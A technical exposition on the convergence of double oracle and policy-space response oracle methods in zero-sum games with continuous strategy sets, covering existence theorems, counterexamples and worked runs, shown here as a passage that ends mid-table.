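# Convergence of double oracle and related methods in games with continuous strategies

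## The double oracle algorithm and why it stops in finite games

The double oracle algorithm solves two-player zero-sum games that are too large to write out in full. It solves a small version of the game, finds each player's best reply in the full game, adds those replies to the small version, and repeats. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it for a robot that has to avoid hidden cameras. Researchers have since applied it and methods derived from it to poker, network defence and StarCraft. In a finite game the procedure must end at an equilibrium. The proof is short, but it does not cover games in which a strategy is a vector of real numbers, the weights of a neural network or a small change to an image.

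### Zero-sum games and the exploitability gap

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Player 1 chooses a strategy x from a set X, player 2 chooses y from a set Y, and they receive u(x, y) and −u(x, y) respectively. Each element of X or Y is called a pure strategy. It can be as short as "rock", or as long as a poker plan that fixes a move for every situation that could arise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies on which it puts its probability. When the players use mixed strategies p and q, player 1's average payoff is U(p, q).

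A best response is a strategy with the highest payoff against a given opponent strategy. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, so some pure strategy does at least as well as any mixture. A search for a best response therefore only needs to cover pure strategies. At an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v. Player 1 can mix strategies to average at least v whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can mix strategies to hold player 1's average to at most v. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* that equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. A player who uses their strategy from any equilibrium secures the value, even if the opponent uses a strategy from a different one, so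 a solver needs to find only one equilibrium.

The exploitability gap measures how far a pair (p, q) is from equilibrium. It adds up what the two players could gain by switching to exact best responses:

$$\text{gap}(p,q)=\Big[\max_{x\in X}U(x,q)-U(p,q)\Big]+\Big[U(p,q)-\min_{y\in Y}U(p,y)\Big]=\max_{x\in X}U(x,q)-\min_{y\in Y}U(p,y)$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when neither player can gain, that is, at equilibrium. Player 1 can guarantee the minimum on the right by playing p, and player 2 can hold player 1 to the maximum by playing q, so the value of the game lies between these two numbers, and the gap is the distance between them.

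A pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε is an ε-equilibrium. Any pair with a gap of at most ε qualifies, but an ε-equilibrium can have a gap as large as 2ε because the gap sums both players' gains. Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable because conventions differ. Much of the literature calls the gap "NashConv" or "exploitability", but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, divide it by the number of players, which halves every figure.

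### The robot problem and the algorithm

In an example from McMahan and colleagues, a robot has to cross a mapped room to a goal. An adversary has placed cameras that the robot cannot detect, and the robot incurs a cost for each moment it is in view. The robot should choose its route at random, because the adversary could point the cameras at any fixed route. The robot's pure strategies are deterministic policies, which assign a direction of movement to every cell of the map. The adversary's pure strategies are the possible camera placements, which determine the cost of each cell.

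The payoff table of this game is too large to write out. Even the coarsest map had 54 × 45 = 2,430 cells with 16 directions in each, which allows up to 16²⁴³⁰ policies. But a best response is easy to compute. If the adversary's mixture is known, the costs can be averaged cell by cell, and the robot faces an ordinary shortest-path problem on the averaged map, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves exactly. A procedure that returns a best response on demand is called a best-response oracle.

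McMahan and colleagues first built a version with an oracle only for the robot, which kept every camera placement in memory. That works for one camera and a few positions. With two cameras and 100 positions, there are 4,950 placements, each with its own list of costs, and 32 such lists took about 236 megabytes on their finest map. So they gave the adversary an oracle too, which is why the algorithm is called double oracle. If player 1 maximises, the algorithm runs as follows.

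1. Choose at least one pure strategy for each player. These starting sets are the populations X′ and Y′.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only their current populations. Linear programming gives an equilibrium (p, q) of it.
3. Call the oracles. One returns x\*, a best response to q from the whole of X, and the other returns y\*, a best response to p from the whole of Y.
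4. Compute the gap, U(x\*, q) − U(p, y\*). If it is zero, or below a chosen tolerance, stop and return (p, q).
5. Otherwise add x\* to X′ and y\* to Y′, and go back to step 2.

If each player starts with one strategy, the restricted game in round t is at most a t × t table, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) observe in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the difficulty therefore lies entirely in computing best responses and in the number of rounds.

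### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and both players start with only rock. Because the game is symmetric, both populations can add the same strategies at each iteration.

| Round | Each population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {R} | rock against rock | paper, gaining 1 | 2 |
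| 2 | {R, P} | paper against paper | scissors, gaining 1 | 2 |
| 3 | {R, P, S} | one third on each | any of the three, gaining 0 | 0 |

In round 1 both players have only rock, so they draw. Paper beats rock, so each player could gain 1 by switching, and the gap is 2. Both players add paper. In round 2 paper scores 1 more than rock against either available move, so both players put all their probability on paper. Scissors beats paper, so the gap is again 2 and both players add scissors. The restricted game is now the full game. Its only equilibrium mixes the three moves equally, and every reply to it averages zero, so the gap is zero and the algorithm stops.

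The gap did not shrink between rounds 1 and 2. A double oracle run can appear to make no progress, or even get worse for a while, and still be one round from the answer. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the method also saves no work in rock-paper-scissors, because the equilibrium uses every move and the populations must therefore contain them all.

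### Why a finite game must stop

The proof has two steps. The first shows that if no new strategy appears, the gap is zero.

Let (p, q) be an equilibrium of the restricted game, and suppose the oracles return x\* and y\* that already belong to X′ and Y′. Because p is a best response to q within X′, which contains x\*, we have U(x\*, q) ≤ U(p, q). Because x\* is a best response from all of X, no strategy in X earns more than U(x\*, q) against q, so player 1 cannot gain by leaving p. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that player 2 cannot gain by leaving q. Both brackets in the gap are therefore zero, and (p, q) is an equilibrium of the full game.

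What remains is to count. By the step just given, a round that ends with a positive gap must add at least one strategy that was not there before, and a finite game has only so many to add. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-DO*, a method that uses machine learning to choose the starting populations, state the resulting bound. If X and Y have |X| and |Y| members and the starting populations have |X₁| and |Y₁|, the number of expansions is at most

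$$|X|-|X_1|+|Y|-|Y_1|$$

For rock-paper-scissors this gives 4. The run above needed 2, because each expansion added a strategy for both players.

The proof requires a finite set of pure strategies, because otherwise the algorithm might never run out of new ones to add. It also requires an exact best-response oracle, because an inexact one could return an old strategy when a better new one exists. The argument further assumes exact payoffs and an exact solution of the restricted game, which linear programming supplies in a finite game with known payoffs. Finiteness is needed only to show that the algorithm eventually stops adding strategies. If the best responses add nothing new, the gap is zero regardless of the number of strategies, and Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prove this as a lemma that also covers infinite strategy sets in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in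 Continuous Games*.

As a forecast of running time the bound is worthless for large games. On the robot's coarsest map it is a number with more than 2,900 digits. The measured runs were short. McMahan and colleagues compared double oracle with one large linear program for the whole problem, solved by the commercial package CPLEX, on a 1 GHz computer:

| Map (cells) | Camera placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
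|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

CPLEX ran low on memory on the 135 × 113 maps, which explains part of the difference on those maps but does not affect the round counts. A robot never needs most of its policies, such as those that wander far off course, and the algorithm never generates them. This is an observation about one family of problems, and the termination proof does not guarantee it for others.

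### PSRO: trained responses and simulated payoffs

Many games have no counterpart to Dijkstra's algorithm. In a game with many steps, finding a best response to a fixed opponent mixture is a single-player planning problem, but it may have too many states to solve. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) studies a cyber-defence game in which computing an exact best response is intractable. Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, for such cases. A pure strategy in PSRO is a policy, usually a neural network that maps a player's observations to its next action. The oracle is reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error in the game.

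PSRO starts with one random policy for each player. In each round, it trains a new network for each player over many episodes. Before every episode, it draws an opponent from the other side's current mixture, and training adjusts the network to score well against these opponents. PSRO then adds the trained networks to the population, plays the new policies against the old ones, records their average scores in a payoff table, and computes new mixtures from the table.

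The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes PSRO as a generalisation of double oracle in three respects: the oracle can be any approximate search, the payoffs can be estimates from simulation, and the mixture that new policies train against need not be an equilibrium of the restricted game. When there are two players and new policies train against an equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is double oracle with an approximate oracle and estimated payoffs.

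Lanctot and colleagues deliberately left the choice of target open because they worried that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture would learn nothing about situations that mixture never reaches. They therefore kept a minimum probability on every policy in the population. Later versions intentionally stop solving the restricted game early. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, conclude that PSRO in practice is closer to continuous learning over a growing list of strategies than to solving a sequence of games. The oracle can also be replaced. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a large language model writes each new policy as a program after reading the rules of the game and, where useful, the opponents' source code.

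The termination proof assumes an exact oracle, so it does not cover a trained one, even when the game is finite. Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker condition that suffices in finite games. If the oracle has some non-zero probability of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists, then PSRO with restricted equilibria as targets reaches an equilibrium given enough rounds, because each success adds a new strategy and there are only finitely many. But a training run doesn't reveal whether this condition holds. When training produces no improvement, the population may be complete, or the training may have failed. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses an exact oracle and a trained one in the same game. The attacker's oracle is exact because it exhaustively searches a finite library of policies. The opposing oracle uses deep reinforcement learning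 with no error bound, so the paper calls its general result an "empirical equilibrium" rather than an exact one.

### Which premise fails when strategies are continuous

Real-valued actions break the premise of a finite list, and a small game is enough to show it. Adam and colleagues test their method on a game in which each player picks a number between −1 and 1 and player 1 receives

$$u(x,y)=5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y$$

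At the equilibrium, player 1 picks x = 1/5, while player 2 picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 otherwise. Exact best responses are easy to compute in this game. Against any mixture, player 1's payoff is a downward-opening parabola in x, and the best response is its peak. Player 2 minimises a quadratic in y, which is equally simple.

If both players start at 0 and the algorithm runs in exact fractions, player 1's population grows to 0, 3/4, 3/8, 3/16, 9/32, 15/64 and so on. From the fourth restricted game on, player 1 mixes a and b, the nearest members of the population on either side of 1/5. The best response to player 2's mixture is then the midpoint of a and b, which is not yet in the population, and the gap is positive, at (b − a)²/2. Repeated halving of these fractions yields only whole numbers divided by powers of two, so it never reaches 1/5. With a tolerance of zero, the algorithm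 therefore never stops, even though every oracle call is exact. Any guarantee for such games has to concern limits or tolerances, and Adam and colleagues prove such a guarantee.

Best responses may also be inexact when the payoff is harder to optimise than a parabola. For a version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing an army among battlefields, Adam and colleagues could still compute exact responses by mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that handles yes-or-no choices. In their one-dimensional experiments, they approximated the best response by the best point on a grid.

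Network weights violate both premises. Oliehoek and colleagues study generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network produces fake data and a classifier network tries to tell it from real data. If the weights are treated as real numbers, each side has infinitely many strategies. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of strategies is technically finite, and Oliehoek and colleagues build their method on that fact. The theorem then applies, but its bound is too large to be useful, because a network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million settings. Limited precision also doesn't help the oracle find a best response. The payoff is a non-linear function of the weights with many local optima, and gradient training, which improves the weights in small steps, can settle in one of them even when a much better network exists.

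The same two failures follow from the definition of the game when the strategies are input perturbations. An attacker may change each pixel value of an image by up to a small fixed amount, and looks for the change that most increases a classifier's error. The permitted changes fill a box in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so there are infinitely many. Restricting the image to the usual 256 brightness levels makes the number finite, but a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with changes of up to 8 levels still allows as many as 17³⁰⁷² perturbations. An exact oracle would have to find the maximum of the classifier's error over the whole box. For a neural network, that error generally has many local maxima, and the usual attack climbs from a starting point to a nearby one. If the attack returns a perturbation already in the population, a more damaging one may still exist elsewhere in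 the box. If the defender responds by training a new classifier, the defender's strategies are network weights, and the difficulties of network weights apply as well.

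## Checking that the game has an equilibrium to converge to

Double oracle can converge to an equilibrium only if the game has one. Finite zero-sum games always do, but some games with infinitely many strategies do not, and in those games a better oracle or more computing time will not help. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on two numbers. The lower value is the most that player 1 can guarantee by mixing, and the upper value is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1:

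$$\underline v=\sup_{p}\,\inf_{y\in Y}U(p,y),\qquad \overline v=\inf_{q}\,\sup_{x\in X}U(x,q)$$

The symbols sup and inf stand for a maximum and a minimum that the players can approach but may not be able to reach. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, and the game has a value when the two are equal. For any pair (p, q), the first term of the exploitability gap is at least the upper value and the second is at most the lower value, so the gap is at least the upper value minus the lower value.

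*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) proves that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when it has a value and each player has a strategy that attains it. If the game has a value but a player can only approach it, it still has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* credits S. H. Tijs with proving the converse, so a zero-sum game without a value has no ε-equilibrium once ε is small enough.

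### Glicksberg's theorem and Sion's theorem

*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) gives the standard existence result. Every continuous game, meaning one in which each player's strategy set is compact and the payoffs are continuous, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The theorem covers any number of players, and for two-player zero-sum games it implies that the lower and upper values are equal.

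The proof shows that there is a pair of mixed strategies that are best responses to each other. Every opponent mixture has a best response because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. Any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, so the set of best responses is convex. The set of all mixed strategies is convex too, and it is compact if two distributions count as close when they give similar averages for continuous functions. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists in finitely many dimensions. Glicksberg extended the theorem to the infinite-dimensional space of distributions.

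A second family of theorems gives conditions for an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that neither player randomises. Von Neumann proved a version for compact convex strategy sets in ordinary space, restated in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023). It requires the payoff to be continuous, concave in player 1's strategy (curving downwards) and convex in player 2's (curving upwards). Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 weakens these conditions. It replaces concavity with quasi-concavity, under which the strategies that earn at least any given amount form a convex set, and makes the mirror-image change for player 2. It also replaces continuity with a one-sided version for each player.

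Mixed strategies provide the convexity that Sion's theorem needs. Whatever the shape of u, the average payoff U(p, q) is linear in each player's probabilities, and a linear function is both concave and convex. A continuous game therefore has a mixed equilibrium even when non-convexity leaves it without a pure one.

The polynomial game from the previous section, with u(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y on the interval from −1 to 1, illustrates this. It is concave in x, but for positive x it is also concave in y, and Sion's theorem needs it to be convex in y. If player 2 picks 1, player 1's best response is 3/4. Player 2 then prefers −1, player 1 responds with −1, and player 2 goes back to 1. Checking the remaining cases shows that no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so an algorithm that returns one pure strategy for each player cannot find one. Player 2 can hold player 1 to about −0.09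 at best with a single number, but to −0.48, the value of the game, by mixing 1 and −1.

### Without compactness: the larger integer wins

In a game that Abraham Wald published in 1945, each player names a positive integer. The player with the larger integer wins 1 from the other, and the players draw if their integers are equal. Different integers are at least 1 apart, so any payoff function on them is continuous. The only condition the game fails is compactness, because the integers have no upper bound.

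For any mixed strategy player 1 uses, player 2 can choose a number N large enough that player 1 rarely names anything higher. Player 2 can then name N + 1 and win almost every time. Player 1 can therefore guarantee only −1, and by symmetry player 2 can hold player 1 only to +1. These lower and upper values are as far apart as the payoffs allow, so every pair of mixed strategies has a gap of 2.

If both players start double oracle at 1, the first restricted game is a draw. Any larger integer is an exact best response, so suppose the oracles return 2. Both players then choose 2 in the new restricted game, the oracles return 3, and the integers keep increasing forever. An oracle that returns a million only makes them increase faster. Every restricted game has value 0, so a user who watches only the value could mistake this for convergence, even though the gap stays at 2.

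Capping the integers makes the game finite and gives it an equilibrium, but at that equilibrium both players choose the cap. Similarly, limiting network weights to make the strategy set compact can produce a solution that lies on the limit. In that case, the designer's choice of limit has determined the solution.

*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) describes a game, "Guess My Number", in which losing compactness is less harmful. Alice picks a natural number and Bob tries to pick the same one. If Alice picks uniformly from 1 to N, she wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N, so the value of the game is a winning probability of 1 for her. But every distribution over the natural numbers gives some number a positive probability, so none of her strategies guarantees a win, and the game has no exact equilibrium.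 Double oracle can still be useful here because when both populations consist of the same N numbers, both players mix uniformly and the gap is 1/N, which falls below any positive tolerance as N grows.

### Without continuity: the Sion–Wolfe game

Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in 1957 that a game on a compact set can also lack a value. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1, and player 1 receives

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12\\ +1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

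Player 2 wins when its choice exceeds player 1's by less than one half. The payoff is discontinuous along the two lines where the players tie.

Player 1 can secure 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, as a check of player 2's possible replies confirms:

| Player 2's choice | Against 0 | Against 1/2 | Against 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
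| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1/3 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

No mixture guarantees player 1 an average above 1/3. If player 1 chooses a number below 1/2 with probability at most 1/3, player 2 can choose 1, which loses only to those numbers. If the probability is greater than 1/3, player 2 can choose a number just under 1/2, close enough that player 1's number is still lower with probability above 1/3. Player 1 then loses more than a third of the time and averages less than 1/3. How close to 1/2 player 2 must go depends on player 1's mixture, so no single choice works against every mixture. Player 2's best mixture puts probability 1/7 on 1/4, 2/7 on 1/2 and 4/7 on 1, and still lets player 1 average as much as 3/7.

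The gap can therefore never fall below 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, or about 0.095. Double oracle can still run, because the payoff takes only three values and so every finite mixture has an exact best response. But a round that added no new strategy would have a gap of zero, so every round must add at least one, and the populations grow without end.

Solving the game on a grid hides the gap between its lower and upper values. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* restricts both players to multiples of 1/n. For every even n ≥ 4, the finite game has value exactly 2/5. A user who refines the grid from 100 steps to 1,000 gets 0.4 both times and could mistake it for the value of the original game. For odd n, the same payoff rule gives 3/7. Odd grids miss one of the two tie lines, and three ways of restoring it give 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2, the last of which is outside the range between the original game's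 lower and upper values.

The paper also shows that changing the 1/2 in the payoff rule slightly gives the game a value. The value is 1/3 if the new number is slightly above 1/2, and 1/2 if it is slightly below. An arbitrary modelling detail can thus determine both whether the game has a value and what that value is. The example also has a practical interpretation, since it is equivalent to a Colonel Blotto game with two battlefields in which one army has a head start.

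### Equilibria with finite and infinite support

Double oracle returns mixtures of finitely many strategies, so an equilibrium is of limited use unless such mixtures can approximate it. Adam and colleagues prove that this is always possible in a continuous game. For every positive ε, such a game has an ε-equilibrium in which both supports are finite.

When the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, a finite grid is enough to find an approximate equilibrium. The grid can be made so fine that moving any strategy to its nearest grid point changes the payoff by at most ε, whatever the opponent does. In an equilibrium of the game restricted to the grid, no player gains by switching to another grid point, so switching to a strategy off the grid gains at most ε. This argument fails for the Sion–Wolfe game because the payoff can jump between neighbouring points however fine the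 grid is. Even for continuous payoffs, a grid is rarely practical, since ten points per coordinate give 10²⁰ strategies in 20 dimensions.

Exact equilibria can require infinitely many strategies. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2008) cites a zero-sum game by Gross whose payoff is a ratio of polynomials. In its only equilibrium, both players use the Cantor measure. The construction of this distribution starts with an interval and repeatedly deletes the middle third of each remaining piece, splitting that piece's probability equally between the two parts left. The support is uncountable, and no single point has positive probability. In such a game double oracle can only approximate the equilibrium, and the populations must grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks.

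In some Colonel Blotto games, too, every equilibrium has uncountable support, and Adam and colleagues cite Brian Roberson's 2006 analysis for this result. The classical Blotto payoff is not continuous, because an army that is only slightly larger still wins the whole battlefield. Continuity is therefore sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. In the version that Adam and colleagues solve, the result on a battlefield rises steadily from −1 to 1 as the difference in forces goes from −c to c, so the payoff is continuous for any positive c.

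Separable games avoid the difficulty. Their payoffs, such as polynomials, are finite sums of products in which each factor depends on only one player's strategy. Stein and colleagues show that if the payoff involves m functions of a player's strategy, there is an equilibrium in which that player mixes at most m + 1 pure strategies. The polynomial game above uses three functions of each player's number (the constant 1, the number and its square), so the bound is four, but its equilibrium uses one strategy for player 1 and two for player 2.

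### Existence without compactness or continuity

Widening the definition of a mixed strategy can remove the need for both hypotheses. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) proves that every game has an equilibrium if probabilities need to add up only over finitely many separate events. Such a "finitely additive" strategy can give every integer probability zero and still have total probability one, as if the player had named an infinitely large number. When both players use such strategies, the average payoff can depend on which player's choice is averaged over first. The result doesn't help double oracle, which builds ordinary finite mixtures.

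A more useful approach is to measure how complicated the payoff is. Suppose every play is either a win or a loss for player 1, and a questioner tries to learn player 1's strategy x. The questioner names a strategy y for player 2, hears whether x wins against it, chooses the next y based on the answer, and continues for d questions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which the questioner can plan the questions so that each of the 2ᵈ possible sequences of answers fits some x. In "Guess My Number" the dimension is 1, because a match identifies the number and leaves nothing to ask. In the larger-integer game it is infinite, because for any d the questioner can start with a range of integers long enough to halve d times.

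Hanneke and colleagues proved that a win-lose game with finite Littlestone dimension has a value, even if both players may mix only finitely many strategies. The result does not require compact strategy sets or a continuous payoff. Such a game has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε but may lack an exact equilibrium, as "Guess My Number" does.

*Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2021) extended the result to payoffs between 0 and 1, using the sequential fat-shattering dimension, which depends on a scale α. The questioner now gives a reference number with each y, and the answer is whether the payoff is at least α/2 above or at least α/2 below that number. If the largest possible d is finite for every positive α, the game has a value, and finite mixtures again suffice.

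A game with infinite dimension may or may not have a value. The value can fail to exist when the game contains an endless "who is higher" pattern, which is a list of strategies for each player in which the winner depends only on whose strategy comes later. Holzman proved that a win-lose game and all its subgames, which restrict the players to some of their strategies, have values exactly when no subgame is a copy of the larger-integer game. The threshold dimension is the size of the largest "who is higher" pattern, and it is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is. A game can contain patterns of every finite size but no endless one, and then it has a value despite its infinite dimension. For real-valued payoffs, Daskalakis and Golowich show that if a game has an endless pattern with two clearly separated payoff levels, at least one of its subgames has no value.

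Finite dimension is a demanding condition, and a game can have an equilibrium without it. Suppose both players choose numbers from 0 to 1, and player 1 wins if x ≥ y. The dimension is infinite, again by halving, and the game restricted to numbers below 1 contains a copy of the larger-integer game. The full game still has an equilibrium, because player 1 always wins by choosing 1. But without continuity, exact double oracle can fail to reduce the gap even when an equilibrium exists. Suppose that both players start at 0, that player 2's oracle always returns the midpoint between player 1's current number and 1, and that player 1's oracle matches player 2's number. These responses are all exact, since any winning number is as good as another. The populations approach 1 but never reach it, and the gap stays at 1.

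### A checklist for a new game

1. **Check that both strategy sets are compact.** For vectors of finitely many real numbers, this means closed and bounded. Image perturbations confined to a box qualify, but network weights need an explicit limit.
2. **Check that the payoff is continuous in both strategies together.** Look for ties, cut-offs and win-or-lose outcomes. Counting a classifier's errors as right or wrong creates jumps, while a smooth loss usually does not. If both checks succeed, Glicksberg's theorem supplies an equilibrium, and finite mixtures can approximate it.
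3. **If the payoff jumps, consider smoothing it.** The equilibrium then belongs to the smoothed game. Try more than one way of smoothing, and be suspicious if the value changes.
4. **If smoothing is not acceptable, look for a finite dimension.** Finite Littlestone dimension, or finite sequential fat-shattering dimension at every scale, guarantees a value and finite ε-equilibria.
5. **If none of this works, search the payoff for a "who is higher" pattern.** Do not treat a stable value on successively finer grids as evidence that the original game has a value.

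## What is proved for compact strategy sets

Adam and colleagues proved that double oracle with exact best responses reaches any positive tolerance after finitely many rounds if both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, which are the first two checks in the list above. The starting populations can be any finite sets. The strategy sets need not be convex, and the payoff need not be concave or convex.

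### The theorem

Let ε be the gap at which the algorithm stops. The theorem has three parts.

1. If the game is finite and ε = 0, the algorithm stops at an equilibrium after finitely many rounds.
2. If the game is infinite and ε = 0, the algorithm may stop at an equilibrium or run forever. If it runs forever, some subsequence of its restricted equilibria converges, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is an equilibrium.
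3. If the game is infinite and ε > 0, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and returns an ε-equilibrium in which both supports are finite.

McMahan and colleagues had already proved Part 1. Part 3 matters most in practice, because any actual run must stop after finitely many rounds. It also guarantees that the payoff at the returned pair is within ε of the value of the game. But the theorem gives no bound on the number of rounds.

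A fine enough grid also contains an ε-equilibrium, as the previous section showed, but choosing its spacing requires knowing how fast the payoff can change. In double oracle, the algorithm generates the points, and the user can tell from the gap when there are enough.

"Converges" in part 2 means "converges weakly". A sequence of mixed strategies p_t converges weakly to p if the average of every continuous function under p_t tends to its average under p. For example, choosing 1/t with certainty converges weakly to choosing 0 with certainty as t grows, although no strategy in the sequence gives 0 any probability.

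### The proof

The argument uses two facts about weak convergence. First, if X and Y are compact, every infinite sequence of pairs of mixed strategies has a weakly convergent subsequence. The sequence of increasing integers in the previous section has no such subsequence. Second, because u is continuous, if p_t, q_t and y_t converge to p, q and y, then U(p_t, q_t) converges to U(p, q), and U(p_t, y_t) converges to U(p, y).

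Let (p_t, q_t) be the restricted equilibrium in round t, and let x_t and y_t be the oracles' best responses to it. Suppose the algorithm never stops.

The first step is to take a limit. By compactness, p_t converges to some p\* and q_t to some q\* along a subsequence of rounds. To prove that (p\*, q\*) is an equilibrium, it is enough to show that player 2 has no better response to p\* than q\*. The argument for player 1 is the same with the signs reversed.

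**Step 2: compare q\* with the strategies that the algorithm finds.** Suppose y enters player 2's population in some round. It stays there, and in every later round q_t is a best response to p_t within the population, so U(p_t, q_t) ≤ U(p_t, y). Player 2 wants the payoff to be low, so this means that q_t does at least as well as y. By continuity, the inequality survives in the limit:

$$U(p^*,q^*)\le U(p^*,y)$$

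Continuity also extends it to any y that is a limit of strategies in the populations.

**Step 3: compare q\* with every other strategy.** Now let y be any strategy in Y, whether or not the algorithm ever finds it. The oracle is exact, so U(p_t, y_t) ≤ U(p_t, y). By the compactness of Y, there is a further subsequence along which the responses y_t converge to some ŷ. Every y_t joins the population, so step 2 applies to ŷ. Taking limits gives

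$$U(p^*,q^*)\le U(p^*,\hat y)\le U(p^*,y)$$

Player 2 therefore gains nothing by leaving q\*, which proves part 2.

**Step 4: show that the gap vanishes.** The response y_t is at least as good for player 2 as q_t, so U(p_t, y_t) ≤ U(p_t, q_t). In the limit, U(p\*, ŷ) ≤ U(p\*, q\*), and step 3 gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal. Hence U(p_t, y_t) tends to U(p\*, q\*). By the same argument, so does U(x_t, q_t). The gap is the difference between these two payoffs, so it tends to zero along the subsequence and falls to ε or below after finitely many rounds. The algorithm then stops with finite populations, because it adds at most one strategy per player in each round. This proves part 3.

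Intuitively, a compact set cannot contain infinitely many responses that are all at least some fixed distance apart, so a new response must eventually be close to an old one. By continuity, the two earn nearly the same payoff against the restricted equilibrium. The old response cannot improve on that equilibrium because it was already available in the restricted game, so the new one can improve on it only slightly.

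Step 4 can fail when the payoff is discontinuous, as it does in the game from the previous section in which player 1 wins if x ≥ y. In the run described there, the gap stays at 1 even though the players' choices approach an equilibrium. Player 2 always responds with a number just above player 1's and wins, but in the limit the two numbers are equal and player 1 wins. The payoff of the responses therefore does not converge to the payoff of their limit.

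Step 2 also relies on the algorithm solving each restricted game exactly and never removing a strategy from a population. The theorem therefore does not cover an implementation that deletes unused strategies to save memory. It also does not cover one with an inexact oracle, because step 3 then holds only up to the oracle's error.

The proof does not use convexity, so the strategy set can consist of separate pieces or combine integer and real variables. The payoff does not need to be differentiable either. But the theorem assumes an oracle that returns exact best responses, and finding one can be hard when the payoff is not concave or not smooth. In *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games*, Votroubek (2026) studies a Colonel Blotto game with three battlefields, where the result on each battlefield is the square root of the difference in forces, with a minus sign for the side that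 sent fewer. This payoff is continuous, but its slope is infinite where the forces are equal. None of the five solvers that Votroubek tried could handle the best-response problem as written. A reformulation with binary variables worked, but after 140 rounds and about eight minutes each player could still gain 0.006 by changing strategy.

### A run that never reaches the equilibrium

The polynomial game from the first section, u(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y on the interval from −1 to 1, is simple enough that we can follow the algorithm's convergence round by round. The game's value is −0.48, and in equilibrium player 1 chooses 1/5.

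Both oracles have simple formulas. If player 1's mixture has mean m and mean square s, then

$$U(p,y)=(5m-1)\,y-2m\,y^2-2s$$

In this run m is never negative, so the expression is a downward-opening parabola in y, or a straight line when m = 0, and its minimum is at −1 or 1. Against player 2's mixture, player 1's payoff is −2x² + kx plus a constant, where k is the average of 5y − 2y². This payoff peaks at x = k/4.

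The table shows the run when both players start at 0. Probabilities are in brackets. The guarantee is the least player 1 can earn with their mixture, and the concession is the most player 1 can earn against player 2's mixture. The gap is the concession minus the guarantee.

| Round | Player 1's mixture | Player 2's mixture | Responses x, y | Guarantee | Concession | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
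| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4, 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0 (5/9), 3/4 (4/9) | 0 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | 3/8, −1 | −1.833 | −0.219 | 1.615 |
| 4 | 0 (7/15), 3/8 (8/15) | 1 (0.775), −1 (0.225) | 3/16, ±1 | −0.550 | −0.480 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 3/16 (14/15), 3/8 (1/15) | 1 (0.813), −1 (0.188) | 9/32, ±1 | −0.484 | −0.467 | 0.018 |
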